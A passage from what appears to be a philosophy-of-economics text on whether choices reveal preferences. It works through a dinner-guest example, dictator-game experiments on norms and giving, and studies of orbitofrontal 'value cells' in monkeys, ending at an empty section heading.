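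In *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference* (2005), Hausman agrees with Sen that many different things influence choice, but argues that economists should treat them as influences on a single kind of preference instead of recognising several kinds. A preference is then a ranking that takes account of everything that matters to the person's choice except her beliefs and the limits on what she can do. So Ruth prefers to leave the last apple, and we can still ask whether this is out of sympathy, manners or a dislike of apples.

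This proposal answers Pettit's worry, since nobody has to act against her own preferences, but it also makes "she preferred it" almost useless as an explanation. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023), Hausman calls the all-inclusive notion a sensible choice for many predictions but a very poor one for understanding how people deliberate. He also says that economists' explanations will be trivial unless they say something about how preferences over actions arise. Sen and Hausman therefore agree that manners can be among the causes of Ruth's choice, and disagree mainly about where to record them. Pettit's objection doesn't affect that point, because a goal Ruth forms in response to a rule still depends on the rule.

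### Calling it a different apple

Economists who want to keep one ranking for Ruth usually redescribe her options. They can say she never turned down and then accepted the same thing, because "the last apple" and "one of two apples" are different options. A utility function that assigns 2 to one of two apples, 1 to taking nothing and 0 to the last apple fits her choices on both evenings. Those choices no longer violate the contraction condition, since the last apple wasn't on the larger menu.

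Often this is common sense. Hausman gives the example of someone who prefers bread to cereal for breakfast when there is butter, and cereal to bread when there isn't. Bread with butter is a different breakfast from bread without it, so hardly anyone would call this person inconsistent.

But the new ranking contains a comparison that we can't test directly, because no basket can offer Ruth both the last apple and one of two apples. We can place one above the other only because "nothing" ranks between them, and that assumes that having nothing is the same option on both evenings. Perhaps it isn't, since going without when there is plenty feels different from going without to be polite. If we split "nothing" in two as well, no option appears on both menus, and we can't infer anything about her ranking on one evening from her choices on the other.

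We can do this with anybody's choices. If every option's description includes the whole menu, no option ever appears on two different menus, so choices from different menus can't conflict. We give whatever the person took a utility of 1 and everything else 0. This makes both the jam shopper and Lena in her contradictory weeks consistent. A similar trick gives a utility function to a robot that only twitches. But a function built this way can't predict anything. If the basket comes round with three apples, every option is new and has no utility yet.

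So the repair needs a limit. John Broome proposes separating two outcomes only when it would be rational to prefer one to the other. It is reasonable for Ruth to care whether someone else will go without, so she may treat the last apple as a separate option. If she took apples from blue baskets but not from green ones, and had no reason to care about the colour, we would have to call her choices inconsistent. To decide whether her choices are consistent, then, we have to judge her reasons, which is close to what Sen said we would need to do.

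Bossert and Suzumura keep the apple's description unchanged and treat the rule as separate from the ranking. They represent a norm as a list of pairs, each made up of a menu and an option the norm forbids on that menu. Ruth's norm has one pair, which forbids apple A when the menu is "nothing or apple A". They require only that each option she chooses be at least as good as the other permitted ones. Her choice on the first evening no longer reveals that she prefers taking nothing to taking the apple, because the norm forbade the apple. Her choice on the second evening shows that she likes taking apple A at least as much as taking nothing, and this ranking fits both choices.

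They also prove that some complete and transitive ranking fits a person's choices under a given norm exactly when those choices meet one condition. Say that one option is revealed to be at least as good as another if she chose it when the other was permitted, or if a chain of such choices leads from the first to the second. If a permitted option is revealed to be at least as good as every other permitted option on a menu, it must be among those she would choose from that menu.

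Ruth would fail this test if she were willing to take only an apple from a basket of two apples and two pears, but only a pear from a basket of three apples and two pears. A rule against taking the last apple wouldn't explain these choices, because it allows either fruit in both cases.

However, the test is demanding only if we know the norm beforehand. Bossert and Suzumura deliberately place almost no restrictions on what a norm may forbid. If we could invent one after watching Ruth, we could say that it forbade everything she didn't take. Only her actual choices would then be permitted, and a ranking that was indifferent between all the options would fit them. This is the same mistake as setting a taxi driver's target at whatever he had just earned. We need separate evidence of the norm, such as what people at the table say about it or how they react when someone breaks it.

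Stating a norm slightly wrong can also lead to strange advice. Bossert and Suzumura discuss Nick Baigent and Wulf Gaertner's formula for the rule that one shouldn't take the uniquely largest piece. Under the formula, a person takes her second choice unless there is a tie for first. That works well enough for slices of cake. But if the basket holds one apple and one orange, and Ruth prefers apples, she has to take the orange, even if everyone else at the table would like the orange too. The formula relies on her own ranking, which is a poor guide to what she should leave for others.

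In their theory of reason-based choice, Franz Dietrich and Christian List describe options by their properties, such as being sweet, filling or the last one in the basket. In any situation only some of these properties matter to the person, and she chooses the option whose relevant properties she ranks highest. The situation can therefore affect her choice in two ways. She may care about how an option relates to the rest of the menu, as Ruth does when she notices that an apple is the last one. Or the situation may change which properties she cares about, so that she thinks about politeness in company and only about taste when she is alone.

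This has an advantage over labelling every option with its menu, because the same properties turn up on new menus. If Ruth cares about not taking the last of something, she should leave the last slice of cake as well, and we can check whether she does. But the modeller has to keep the list of properties short and fixed. If it can include properties unique to one occasion, such as "was in the basket at 8:15 on Tuesday", the theory is again compatible with any choice.

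Hausman suggests a more practical limit in a dispute with the philosopher Johanna Thoma. Thoma drinks coffee one morning because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she wants to stay calm for an important meeting. She argues that a ranking that held in every context would have to cover options described in far more detail than people have in mind, so the preferences in decision theory can't be ordinary mental states. Hausman replies that we need to add only the details that matter for the question, in this case whether she has an important meeting that morning. Such a model will sometimes be wrong, for instance when she drinks tea on a quiet day because she has a sore throat. He accepts this because he regards a ranking that never depends on context as an idealisation. That is reasonable for predicting breakfast drinks, but someone has to notice which changes in context matter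 before relying on the model.

### When the guest becomes the host

Suppose an observer watches Ruth at twenty dinners in other people's homes. He infers that she ranks taking one of several apples above taking none, and taking none above taking the last apple. He uses this ranking to predict correctly what she takes at the next ten dinners. Then Ruth hosts a dinner herself, and at the end of the meal one apple is left in the bowl.

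The observer expects Ruth to leave the last apple. Instead she picks it up and offers it to the guest beside her. His ranking doesn't cover this because it concerns only what Ruth has for herself. The guest declines, and when everyone has gone home, Ruth eats the apple in the kitchen, although according to the ranking she would rather have nothing. The observer can add "the last apple, at home, after the guests have left" to his list of options, but he couldn't have known beforehand where to rank it.

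Someone who knew that Ruth leaves the last apple for others, and that she thinks a host should look after her guests, could have predicted both actions, but he would also need to know how seriously she takes these rules. If she had left apples at other people's tables only because she feared what they would think, she might have hidden this one before dessert.

The observer would also give Ruth bad advice about her guests. If they have been leaving the last apple too, he will tell her that they would rather have nothing than an apple, and that she can buy less fruit. Ruth knows that they decline the apple because it is the last one, so next time she puts out a few more than she expects them to eat, and they help themselves.

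## Sharing money with a stranger: a taste for giving or a social norm

Ruth is invented, so we could stipulate that a rule kept her from taking the last apple. With real people, researchers have to find out why they chose as they did. A common experiment is the dictator game, in which one participant, the dictator, receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger. The stranger has no say, neither learns who the other is, and they play only once, so the dictator has nothing to gain by giving. Yet List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, notes that usually more than 60 per cent of dictators give something, and that the average gift is about 20 per cent of the money.

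In the dictator game, players may give money to a stranger because they want the stranger to have it. Economists can then include the stranger's money in a player's utility function as another good, alongside her own money. Or players may be following a norm about sharing, in which case their gifts should change when the situation calls for a different norm.

### Altruism at different prices

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, made the best case for treating altruism as an ordinary preference. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens with a stranger, and varied how many points a token was worth to the student and to the stranger. Each point was worth 10 cents. In one decision, the student had 60 tokens, each worth 1 point if she kept it and 2 points if she gave it away. In another, a token was worth 2 points to her and 1 to the stranger. The price of giving,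 the number of points she gave up for each point the stranger got, ranged from a quarter to 4. Each student made 8 or 11 decisions, and the experimenters carried out one of them, chosen at random.

Each decision works like a budget, so Andreoni and Miller could use GARP, the test economists use on shoppers, to check the choices for contradictions. Eighteen students contradicted themselves, and only three of them had an efficiency index below 0.95. The test was reasonably hard to pass by luck, since 78 per cent of simulated random choosers failed it with eight decisions and 95 per cent with eleven. For nearly everyone, some utility function over the two people's money fitted the choices almost perfectly.

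The choices of 43 per cent of the students exactly fitted one of three simple utility functions. The table shows what each function implies for the two decisions above, with the dictator's points first.

| What the dictator maximises | Passing doubles a token's value | Holding doubles a token's value | Exact fit | Exact or nearest fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own points | 60 and 0 | 120 and 0 | 23% | 47% |
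| The smaller of the two amounts | 40 and 40 | 40 and 40 | 14% | 30% |
| The total | 0 and 120 | 120 and 0 | 6% | 22% |

Andreoni and Miller fitted more flexible functions to the remaining students and used the whole set of functions to predict behaviour in other experiments. A prisoner's dilemma they had run earlier provided a transfer test, though not a very strict one. The functions predicted that between 6 and 22 per cent of choices would be cooperative, and 20 per cent were.

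Some evidence already suggested that money was not all that mattered. In one session, 8 of 34 students gave up some of their own money to reduce a stranger's, mostly when the stranger was due to get more than they were. Andreoni and Miller also left two well-known studies out of their comparison because hiding each dictator's decision even from the experimenters seemed to change the situation. Dictators in those studies gave only 9 and 15 per cent. Andreoni and Miller concluded that theories of altruism might have to include features of the game and its context.

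### When the dictator can also take

List varied the dictator's options across four groups. In the first, he gave both players $5 and the dictator another $5, which she could share with the stranger in steps of 50 cents. Dictators in the second group could also take $1 from the stranger, and those in the third could take any amount up to $5. The fourth group had the same options as the third, but both players had first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

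| Menu | Dictators | Share who gave | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| The same, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

Suppose that Ines cares only about how the money ends up, and that she gives $2 from the first menu. She must then rank giving $2 above giving nothing. The second menu has the same options plus taking $1. She will take the $1 if she likes that best, and otherwise she will still give $2. She has no reason to switch to giving nothing, because she can still give $2 and still prefers to.

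Leaving ties aside, anyone who chooses exactly zero from the second menu would therefore also have chosen it from the first. If the experimenter assigns menus at random, the two groups should contain the same mix of rankings, apart from sampling error. Adding the option to take can then lower the share of people who choose zero, but can't raise it.

In List's experiment, the share of dictators who neither gave nor took money rose. With the first menu, 7 of the 24 dictators, or 29 per cent, gave nothing. With the second, List's averages imply that about 10 of the 46 took the dollar, so about 20, or 43 per cent, neither gave nor took. The share should not rise if dictators rank only money splits, but with groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

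The test is more sensitive if we assume that a dictator likes a split less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. Ines, who wants to give $2, would then rather give nothing than take $1, so the new option to take $1 should not change her choice. The share of dictators who give should stay the same, but in List's experiment it halved.

Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, used this reasoning in three experiments. In the first, 6 of 26 dictators gave when they could only give, and 1 of 29 gave when they could also take. In the second, 23 of 33 and 15 of 32 gave, which is weaker evidence. In the third and strictest test, dictators had £10 and strangers had £5. Of the 31 dictators who could give up to £3, 17 gave something. Another 29 could take up to £3 but could not give. Any of them who would have liked to give should have taken nothing, but only 5 took nothing. Bardsley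 estimates that about two-thirds of the givers would have taken money if they had been in the other group.

He points out that this is compatible with Andreoni and Miller's data, because all their menus of that kind offered only gifts. Their functions handled new prices quite well but can't explain why people stop giving when taking becomes possible.

Bardsley suggests two explanations. Participants may look for cues about how they are supposed to behave, and a menu that offers only gifts suggests they should give. Or they may judge how kind an act is by its place on the menu, so that giving nothing seems mean when it is the worst they can do and fairly decent when they could have taken £2. He prefers the first explanation because, in his first experiment, 77 per cent of dictators chose the meanest option when that meant giving nothing, but only 48 per cent did when it meant taking as much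 as possible. So an option's place on the menu can't be all that matters, though it may still matter somewhat. Ownership seems to matter too. When List's participants had earned their money, 66 per cent of the dictators neither gave nor took.

An economist could keep a single ranking by treating "giving nothing when I could have taken" as a separate option, just as we could relabel Ruth's last apple. That ranking would fit List's results, but it wouldn't have predicted them.

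### Paying to leave unseen

In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) asked each of 40 dictators to decide how to divide $10 with someone in the same room who didn't yet know about the game. They then made each dictator a surprise offer to take $9 instead, in which case the other person would get nothing and never learn that there had been a game. Eleven of the 40 accepted, as did 9 of 21 in a repeat of the experiment. Across the two groups, 43 dictators had planned to give something, and 17 of them took the $9.

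These 17 probably had not wanted the stranger to have the money. Suppose Ines had planned to split the $10 equally. She could have kept $9 and given $1 instead, so she must have thought the equal split at least as good. If she wants the stranger to have money, she prefers $9 for her and $1 for him to $9 for her and nothing for him. She should therefore have preferred her equal split to leaving with $9, but she left. Selfishness doesn't explain her leaving either, because a selfish dictator would have stayed and kept all $10.

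Dana and colleagues checked whether some people had accepted the $9 because they had second thoughts, or just because the experimenters offered it. They made the same offer to 24 dictators whose gifts would reach the stranger as an unexplained extra payment for another task, and only one accepted. So people were paying to keep the stranger from knowing they'd had $10 to share.

Dana and colleagues suggest the utility function

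U = X − m − α|μ − m|

where X is the money the dictator starts with, m is her gift, μ is what she thinks the stranger expects and α is how much she minds departing from that. Suppose Ines thinks the stranger expects $5, and her α is 2. Giving $5 has a utility of 5, and giving nothing has a utility of 10 − 2 × 5 = 0, so she gives $5. But if she leaves, the stranger expects nothing, and her utility is 9. Someone with an α of 0.5 would keep the whole $10 if she had to play, for a utility of 7.5, but she too would rather leave. Three of the 18 dictators who had planned to give nothing did pay to leave.

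When the stranger will never know about the game, μ is zero and the function implies that nobody gives. But 13 of those 24 dictators gave something. Dana and colleagues accept that some people care about the other person's welfare, which their function leaves out.

### What a gift says about welfare

Economists often treat people's choices as evidence of what is good for them, but Ines's plan to give $5 isn't good evidence that she would be better off if the stranger had the money, though he clearly would be. If we saw only her plan, we might conclude that she is better off sharing the money than keeping it, and that she benefits from having the chance to share. But she then gave up that chance, along with a dollar she could have kept.

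Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to judge welfare when a person's choices conflict. Roughly, they say that she unambiguously chooses x over y if she never chooses y when x is available. In their view, a planner should follow her unambiguous choices and accept that the others give no clear guidance.

Suppose that Ines gives $1 from List's first menu and nothing from his second. She then chooses $9 for herself and $6 for the stranger over $10 and $5 from the first menu, but does the reverse from the second. Since she doesn't unambiguously choose either split over the other, the planner can't say whether giving the dollar is better for her. But if she never throws money away, she unambiguously chooses $10 and $5 over $9 and $5, so the planner can say that destroying one of her dollars would be bad for her.

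This works only if we count the splits on the two menus as the same options, so Bernheim and Rangel also need a limit on relabelling. They suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if somebody else made the decision. A car's colour would, but the stranger's opinion of Ines probably wouldn't, since he would have no reason to blame her for a planner's decision. By that test, the planner should leave the stranger's opinion out of the description of the options and accept that Ines's choices conflict.

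Bernheim and Rangel also allow the planner to disregard some choices, such as those made in situations that confuse or manipulate the chooser. The planner can't determine from Ines's choices whether to disregard a gift she made because she felt watched.

Even an unambiguous choice can be a poor guide to what someone wants. If Ines dreaded disapproval so much that she gave half on every menu, she would unambiguously choose to give, even though she might be delighted if the custom disappeared. Bernheim and Rangel would not see this as an objection to their proposal, because they define welfare by people's choices, not the aims behind them. The planner then doesn't have to guess at motives, but "better for Ines" no longer implies that she is happier or gets more of what she wants.

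### Measuring the norm separately

Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, looked for evidence of the norm other than the gifts themselves. They asked 199 people who only read about the games to rate how socially appropriate each possible action was, on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The experimenters picked one action at random and paid a bonus of $5 or $10 to everyone whose rating matched the most common one in the session. This gave raters a reason to report what they thought others would consider appropriate rather than their own opinion.

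Krupka and Weber compared two games with the same eleven possible final splits. In one, the dictator started with $10 and the stranger with nothing. In the other, each started with $5 and the dictator could give or take. A dictator who ends up with $8 has given $2 in the first game and taken $3 in the second, and raters thought taking the $3 was worse.

They then had 106 other people play one of the games for real money, and fitted the function

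u = βπ + γN

where π is the dictator's money and N is the average rating, from −1 to 1. The estimates were 0.656 for β and 1.858 for γ. One point on the rating scale was therefore worth 1.858/0.656, or about $2.83, and going from the worst rating to the best was worth $5.66. The table adds $2.83 times the rating to the dictator's money. Dictators are more likely to choose an option with a higher value, though not certain to.

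| Final split | Rating if the dictator starts with $10 | Value | Rating if each starts with $5 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 and $0 | −0.80 | $7.73 | −0.90 | $7.45 |
| $8 and $2 | −0.44 | $6.75 | −0.67 | $6.10 |
| $5 and $5 | 0.87 | $7.46 | 0.93 | $7.63 |

Keeping everything is slightly ahead in the first game and the equal split is slightly ahead in the second, while the split in between loses the most. Excluding the few who gave away more than half, 17 per cent of dictators chose the equal split in the first game and 37 per cent in the second. The share who left the stranger with $1 to $4 fell from 46 to 28 per cent. No ranking of final splits could explain these changes, because both games offered the same splits.

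The ratings also help explain the earlier puzzles. Raters scored giving nothing at −0.75 in List's first game, but at only −0.26 when the dictator could have taken a dollar. They also rated an experiment by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber in which dictators could leave unseen with the full $10. They scored keeping the $10 in the ordinary game at −0.80 and leaving with it at −0.07. When leaving was possible, most dictators left, and average giving fell by about half.

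Using the weights from their own experiment, Krupka and Weber correctly predicted the general pattern of change in both studies. This is a better transfer test than Andreoni and Miller's, but Krupka and Weber had to collect new ratings for each game because their function doesn't predict how people will rate the options on a menu. The function also predicted more fairness than List observed in his game, which had smaller stakes. When Krupka and Weber fitted it to List's data, going from the worst rating to the best was worth only $2.67.

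Nearly all raters rated the equal split as appropriate, even though most dictators kept more than half, which suggests that the raters weren't just guessing what most dictators do. The ratings also don't seem to depend on the rater's role. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, collected them separately from dictators, recipients and people with no stake in the game, and found that the norms were stable across the three roles.

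### People who wait at a red light

People can agree about a norm and still differ in how much they mind breaking it. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2016), in *Norms Make Preferences Social*, measured this difference with a task that involved no sharing. Participants walked a stick figure past a series of red traffic lights on a screen. The instructions told them to wait for green, and waiting cost them money. Nobody else gained or lost, so even a generous person had no reason to wait unless she cared about following the rule.

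Those who waited longer gave more in the dictator game. They also insisted on larger offers in the ultimatum game, where the second player can reject the split and leave both with nothing. In another experiment, participants repeatedly chose how much to pay into a common fund. Groups whose members had waited a long time kept up their contributions, while contributions collapsed in groups whose members hadn't. When Kimbrough and Vostroknutov did not sort people into groups this way, waiting times did not predict contributions. They take this as a sign that the waiting task doesn't simply pick out generous people.

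In their model, a dictator loses more utility the further she departs from the norm and the more sensitive she is to it. Suppose the norm is to split $10 equally, and keeping d dollars more than $5 lowers her utility by φd², where φ is her sensitivity to the norm. She then maximises d − φd², so she keeps 1/(2φ) dollars more than her half, up to the full $10. If φ is 0.1 she keeps everything, and if φ is 0.25 she keeps $7. But if the norm lets people keep what they have earned, both dictators will keep all the money they worked for. Someone who just wanted the stranger to have money would presumably still give some.

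Researchers have since simplified the task. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2018), in *A portable method of eliciting respect for social norms*, ask people to choose between two actions, one of which is costly. *Why people follow rules* (2025) uses a single red light. Participants start with a dollar and lose 5 cents a second, so waiting 12 seconds for the green light costs them 60 cents. The experiments also control whether breaking the rule affects anyone else, which separates respect for the rule from concern for other people.

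Waiting and giving may also be linked because some people want to be good participants. The experimenter sets the rule about red lights, and someone who obeys it for that reason may also give money because she thinks a good participant would. This is close to Bardsley's first explanation. If this is why she gives, she might not give to a stranger outside the experiment.

### Does the norm term describe a cause?

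Krupka and Weber's function is partly an as-if model. We have no reason to think that dictators multiply a rating by 1.858, and the $5.66 summarizes how a group of people chose. But the norm term has some independent support, unlike the penalty we invented for Ruth. Krupka and Weber measured the norm without looking at the gifts, and Kimbrough and Vostroknutov found that people who respect an unrelated rule give more.

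If the norm drives giving, changing the norm must change what people give. Dana and colleagues came closest to testing this when they hid the game from the stranger, and the share of dictators who paid to leave fell from 43 to 4 per cent. This is good evidence that dictators leave partly because of what the stranger knows. The implication for norms is less clear, since someone who shares because she thinks she ought to should share whether or not the stranger knows. Both the ratings and the gifts changed between Krupka and Weber's two games, but so did who held the money at the start, which might affect gifts for other reasons.

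A cleaner experiment would keep the game the same and tell only some dictators that earlier raters saw nothing wrong with keeping everything. If those dictators believed it and gave less, the norm would be one cause of giving. Krupka and Weber mention a few studies that changed the context in ways likely to strengthen or weaken a norm, and people's behaviour changed in the expected direction. The norm is therefore a plausible cause of much of the giving, even though the formula that weighs it against money is only a convenient summary.

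A charity would raise money differently depending on which account it believed. If donors want the cause to have money, the charity can attract them by matching their gifts. If they give because refusing is awkward, a collector at the door may raise more than a letter, but some people will avoid answering. Subsidies may not attract the donors a charity wants. When Lazear and colleagues subsidised sharing, more people chose to enter the game, but the additional entrants were mainly the least generous.

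## Monkeys choosing between juices: looking for utility in the brain

Krupka and Weber had evidence of a norm that was independent of the gifts they wanted to explain. Neuroscientists have looked for similar evidence of utility by recording from single brain cells while an animal chooses. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported that the activity of some cells in monkeys' brains varies with how much a juice is worth to the monkey. If the monkey's choices depend on those cells, its utility function describes something in its brain as well as summarizing what it chose.

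### An exchange rate for juice

In each trial, a monkey saw two juices offered in different amounts, one on each side of a screen, and chose one by moving its eyes to it. By varying the amounts, researchers can work out how much of one juice the monkey will give up for the other.

Suppose we give a monkey a choice between 2 drops of grape juice and varying amounts of apple juice. It chooses the apple juice on 20 per cent of trials when there are 4 drops of it, and on 80 per cent when there are 9. To estimate the amount at which the monkey would choose each juice equally often, we can fit an S-shaped curve on which the log odds of choosing apple juice increase linearly with the logarithm of its amount. Since 20 and 80 per cent are equally far from 50, this amount is halfway between 4 and 9 on the logarithmic scale, at √(4 × 9) = 6 drops. One drop of grape juice is therefore worth 3 drops of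 apple juice to the monkey.

The curve also predicts choices between new amounts. With a drops of apple juice and g drops of grape juice, the log odds of taking the apple are 3.42 × ln(a/3g). The monkey should therefore choose 4 drops of apple over 1 of grape on about 73 per cent of trials. This prediction assumes that two drops are worth twice as much as one.

So far the exchange rate is only a summary of choices, like Mara's 0.7 for the pear. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad used such exchange rates to interpret their recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region of the frontal lobe just above the eyes. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes three types of cell. An offer value cell encodes the value of one particular juice on offer. A chosen value cell encodes the value of whichever juice the monkey takes, and a chosen juice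 cell encodes only which juice that is. The table shows what each would encode for our monkey, with values in drops of apple juice.

| On offer | Monkey takes | Offer value cell for apple | Offer value cell for grape | Chosen value cell | Chosen juice cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 apple or 1 grape | Apple | 4 | 3 | 4 | Apple |
| 4 apple or 2 grape | Grape | 4 | 6 | 6 | Grape |
| 6 apple or 1 grape | Apple | 6 | 3 | 6 | Apple |

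The chosen value cell responds equally to 2 drops of grape juice and 6 of apple juice, although they differ in taste and volume. A cell that encoded volume would respond differently to them. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad tested other variables, such as the total value of the two offers and the difference between them, but these explained the recordings less well. The cells' responses did not depend on which side of the screen each offer appeared on or which direction the monkey had to move its eyes.

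In a second study, the two researchers offered three juices in different pairs. A cell that encoded the value of apple juice did so the same way whether the alternative was grape juice or something else. They called this menu invariance. An animal that always picks the higher of two menu-invariant values has transitive preferences, so it can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In the Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007), Padoa-Schioppa called transitivity "the hallmark of rational economic choice", and these cells offered a possible explanation of it.

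However, the cells adjust to the range of amounts on offer. As *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* explains, the narrower the range, the more an offer value cell's firing changes with each drop. If the largest offer of apple juice falls from 10 drops to 5, each drop comes to change the firing rate by twice as much. Monkeys' preferences between juices don't shift when this happens, so the brain must correct for it somewhere. A firing rate therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of utility, and researchers need to know what the monkey has recently been offered to interpret it.

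### Changing what the cells do

Recordings can't show whether these cells influence the choice or only reflect it. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) tested this by passing small electric currents through the region while monkeys chose. This was difficult because cells for different juices lie side by side, so a current that excites the apple cells also excites the grape cells.

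They solved this by using the cells' adjustment to range. Suppose our monkey has been offered up to 9 drops of apple juice and up to 2 of grape, which it values as much as 6 drops of apple. If a current raises the firing of both sets of cells by a tenth of their full range, the apple juice will seem worth 0.9 drops of apple more and the grape juice only 0.6 more. An indifferent monkey should now lean towards apple. If the grape juice had the wider range of values, the same current should push the monkey towards grape. Over 96 sessions with two monkeys, a low current shifted choices in this way.

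In the paper's *Peer Review File*, one of the journal's referees suggested that the current might instead have stopped the monkeys from evaluating either offer, so that they fell back on the juice they had chosen most often. This could produce the same shift, because the juice with the wider range also tended to be chosen more often. Ballesta and his colleagues therefore examined 31 sessions in which the monkeys had chosen the two juices about equally often, and still found the shift.

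In another experiment, the researchers showed the two offers one after the other. Applying a stronger current during one offer made monkeys more likely to take the other. When applied during the second offer, the current also made their choices more erratic, as if it had interfered with the comparison. The referees' doubts are harder to dismiss here. A strong current may excite nerve fibres that only pass through the region, and elsewhere in the brain currents of this size usually activate cells rather than disrupt them. The researchers conceded that they couldn't exclude an effect on passing fibres, but pointed to similar results in mice from a method that avoids the problem. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, they later found that even a weak current could disrupt the comparison while leaving the values of the offers unchanged.

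The low-current result is the best evidence that something resembling a utility function can drive an animal's choices. It also shows why value cells wouldn't settle questions of welfare. If a current makes a monkey choose apple juice more often, that gives us no reason to think apple juice has become better for the monkey.

Padoa-Schioppa says in an account by WashU Medicine that choosing a career or a spouse probably uses the same circuit as choosing a juice. The evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. Petracca (2022), in *The utility of goods or actions*, points out that choices made out of habit or on moral grounds don't seem to need the orbitofrontal cortex. When options differ in physical effort, a different region, the anterior cingulate cortex, appears to combine that effort with the benefits. Petracca also notes that even a restaurant customer may want to pick up two bottles of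 wine and read the labels before choosing, which a monkey in front of a screen can't do.

Studies in rats conflict over whether choice depends on the orbitofrontal cortex. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, switched off the inner part of this region and found no change in how the rats chose between goods. They had already found the same for the outer part. Switching off the inner part did disrupt the same rats' behaviour in another task, so the method was clearly working. But Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats in a different choice task needed both the orbitofrontal cortex and the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain.

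Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) argue in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values* that the orbitofrontal cortex represents how a task or environment is organised, which helps an animal predict outcomes, including their value. An animal that has already experienced the options directly can choose without this region. This might explain Gardner's results in rats, though rat and monkey brains may also differ.

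In people, the evidence comes mostly from brain scans and injuries. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe a study in which patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex made more intransitive choices between foods than healthy people did. We would expect this if the damage disrupted the calculation or comparison of values. But the injuries were usually large, and trouble keeping track of the options could also make someone choose inconsistently.

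### Choosing without a common scale

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that brains normally give each option a value, meaning a single number in units that apply to everything from food to free time. They accept that the brain may be able to calculate such numbers, but think it usually chooses in other ways, for example by comparing options one feature at a time, as Gigerenzer's checklist for gambles does.

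They also argue that cells can seem to encode value when they encode something else. Suppose a monkey sees only three options, and each cell responds to them arbitrarily. Some cells will happen to fire most for the best option and least for the worst, while others will do the reverse. A researcher could then predict an option's value from the cells' combined activity, even though the cells encode only which option it is. More valuable options also attract more attention and lead to more vigorous movements, so activity linked to either would rise with value.

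Hayden and Niv propose a test that cells should fail if they only identify the offers. One picture promises 0.1 ml of juice and another promises 0.2 ml. If the cells encode value, two copies of the first picture should produce about the same activity as one of the second, even if the monkey has never seen the two copies together. Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had checked this. Passing would be strong evidence that the cells encode value, but failure would be harder to interpret, because a second helping may be worth less to the monkey than the first. A fairer version would use the monkey's choices to find a single offer worth as much as the two copies together.

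In the low-current experiment, the effect of the current depended on the range of amounts. This is difficult to explain if the cells only identify juices, and less difficult if they encode how strongly the monkey leans towards each option. In an earlier study by Tremblay and Schultz, cells responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly when it was worse. Hayden and Niv take this as a sign that the brain had already compared the options, while Padoa-Schioppa and Cai think the cells had just adjusted to a new range. If the first explanation is right, the response should change at once when the alternative changes unexpectedly from one trial to the next, whereas full adjustment to a range seems to take at least 10 to 20 trials. Menu invariance favours the second explanation, though Hayden and Niv read most of the other studies as favouring the first.

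They propose instead that animals learn directly what to do. Suppose four levers give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An animal can begin with no preference, repeat whatever turns out better than expected and do less of whatever turns out worse. It may end up always pressing the third lever, so that its tendencies to press the four levers are 0, 0, 1 and 0. These tendencies get the animal the most juice, but they don't show that the fourth lever is as good as the third or that the second is better than the first.

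Hayden and Niv cite an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues in which people seemed to learn in this way. The participants learned which of two symbols was more likely to bring a reward, and which of two others was less likely to bring a punishment. They then chose between the worse of the rewarding symbols and the better of the punishing ones. Anyone who had learned the symbols' values should have taken the rewarding symbol, which sometimes brought a reward and never a punishment. People tended to take the punishing one, which had been the right choice in its original pair.

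This is good evidence that people don't always rely on values, but those people had to learn the outcomes of their options by trial and error. The monkeys could see how much juice was on offer, and the amounts varied from trial to trial. A monkey could respond to those amounts without putting them on a common scale, but its rule would have to produce the same trade-offs as a rule that used one.

Hayden and Niv's most general objection is that researchers infer an option's value from an animal's choices and then look for cells whose activity matches it, so any cell that follows choices closely will look like a value cell. They suggest changing someone's preference for an option without changing what it is worth, for instance by drawing attention to the option, and checking whether the cells' activity follows the preference. In experiments of this kind, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex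 did change. But the test assumes that an option has a worth apart from anyone's preference for it, an assumption many economists would reject.

*Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* comes closest to a reply. It treats the value cells as a way to avoid this circularity, because they let researchers measure values without relying only on choices. That is partly right: researchers need choices to identify the cells, but they can then predict what stimulating the cells will do, and the prediction can fail.

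In 2024, Bromberg-Martin and colleagues found cells in the lateral habenula, a small structure deep in the brain, that combined the value of a reward with the value monkeys placed on finding out about it early. Altering activity there influenced the monkeys' choices. This supports the idea that the brain uses a common scale of value, but not that the scale is found only in the orbitofrontal cortex. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, from 2025, still presents value as one theory of what the orbitofrontal cortex does.

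### A chooser without neurons

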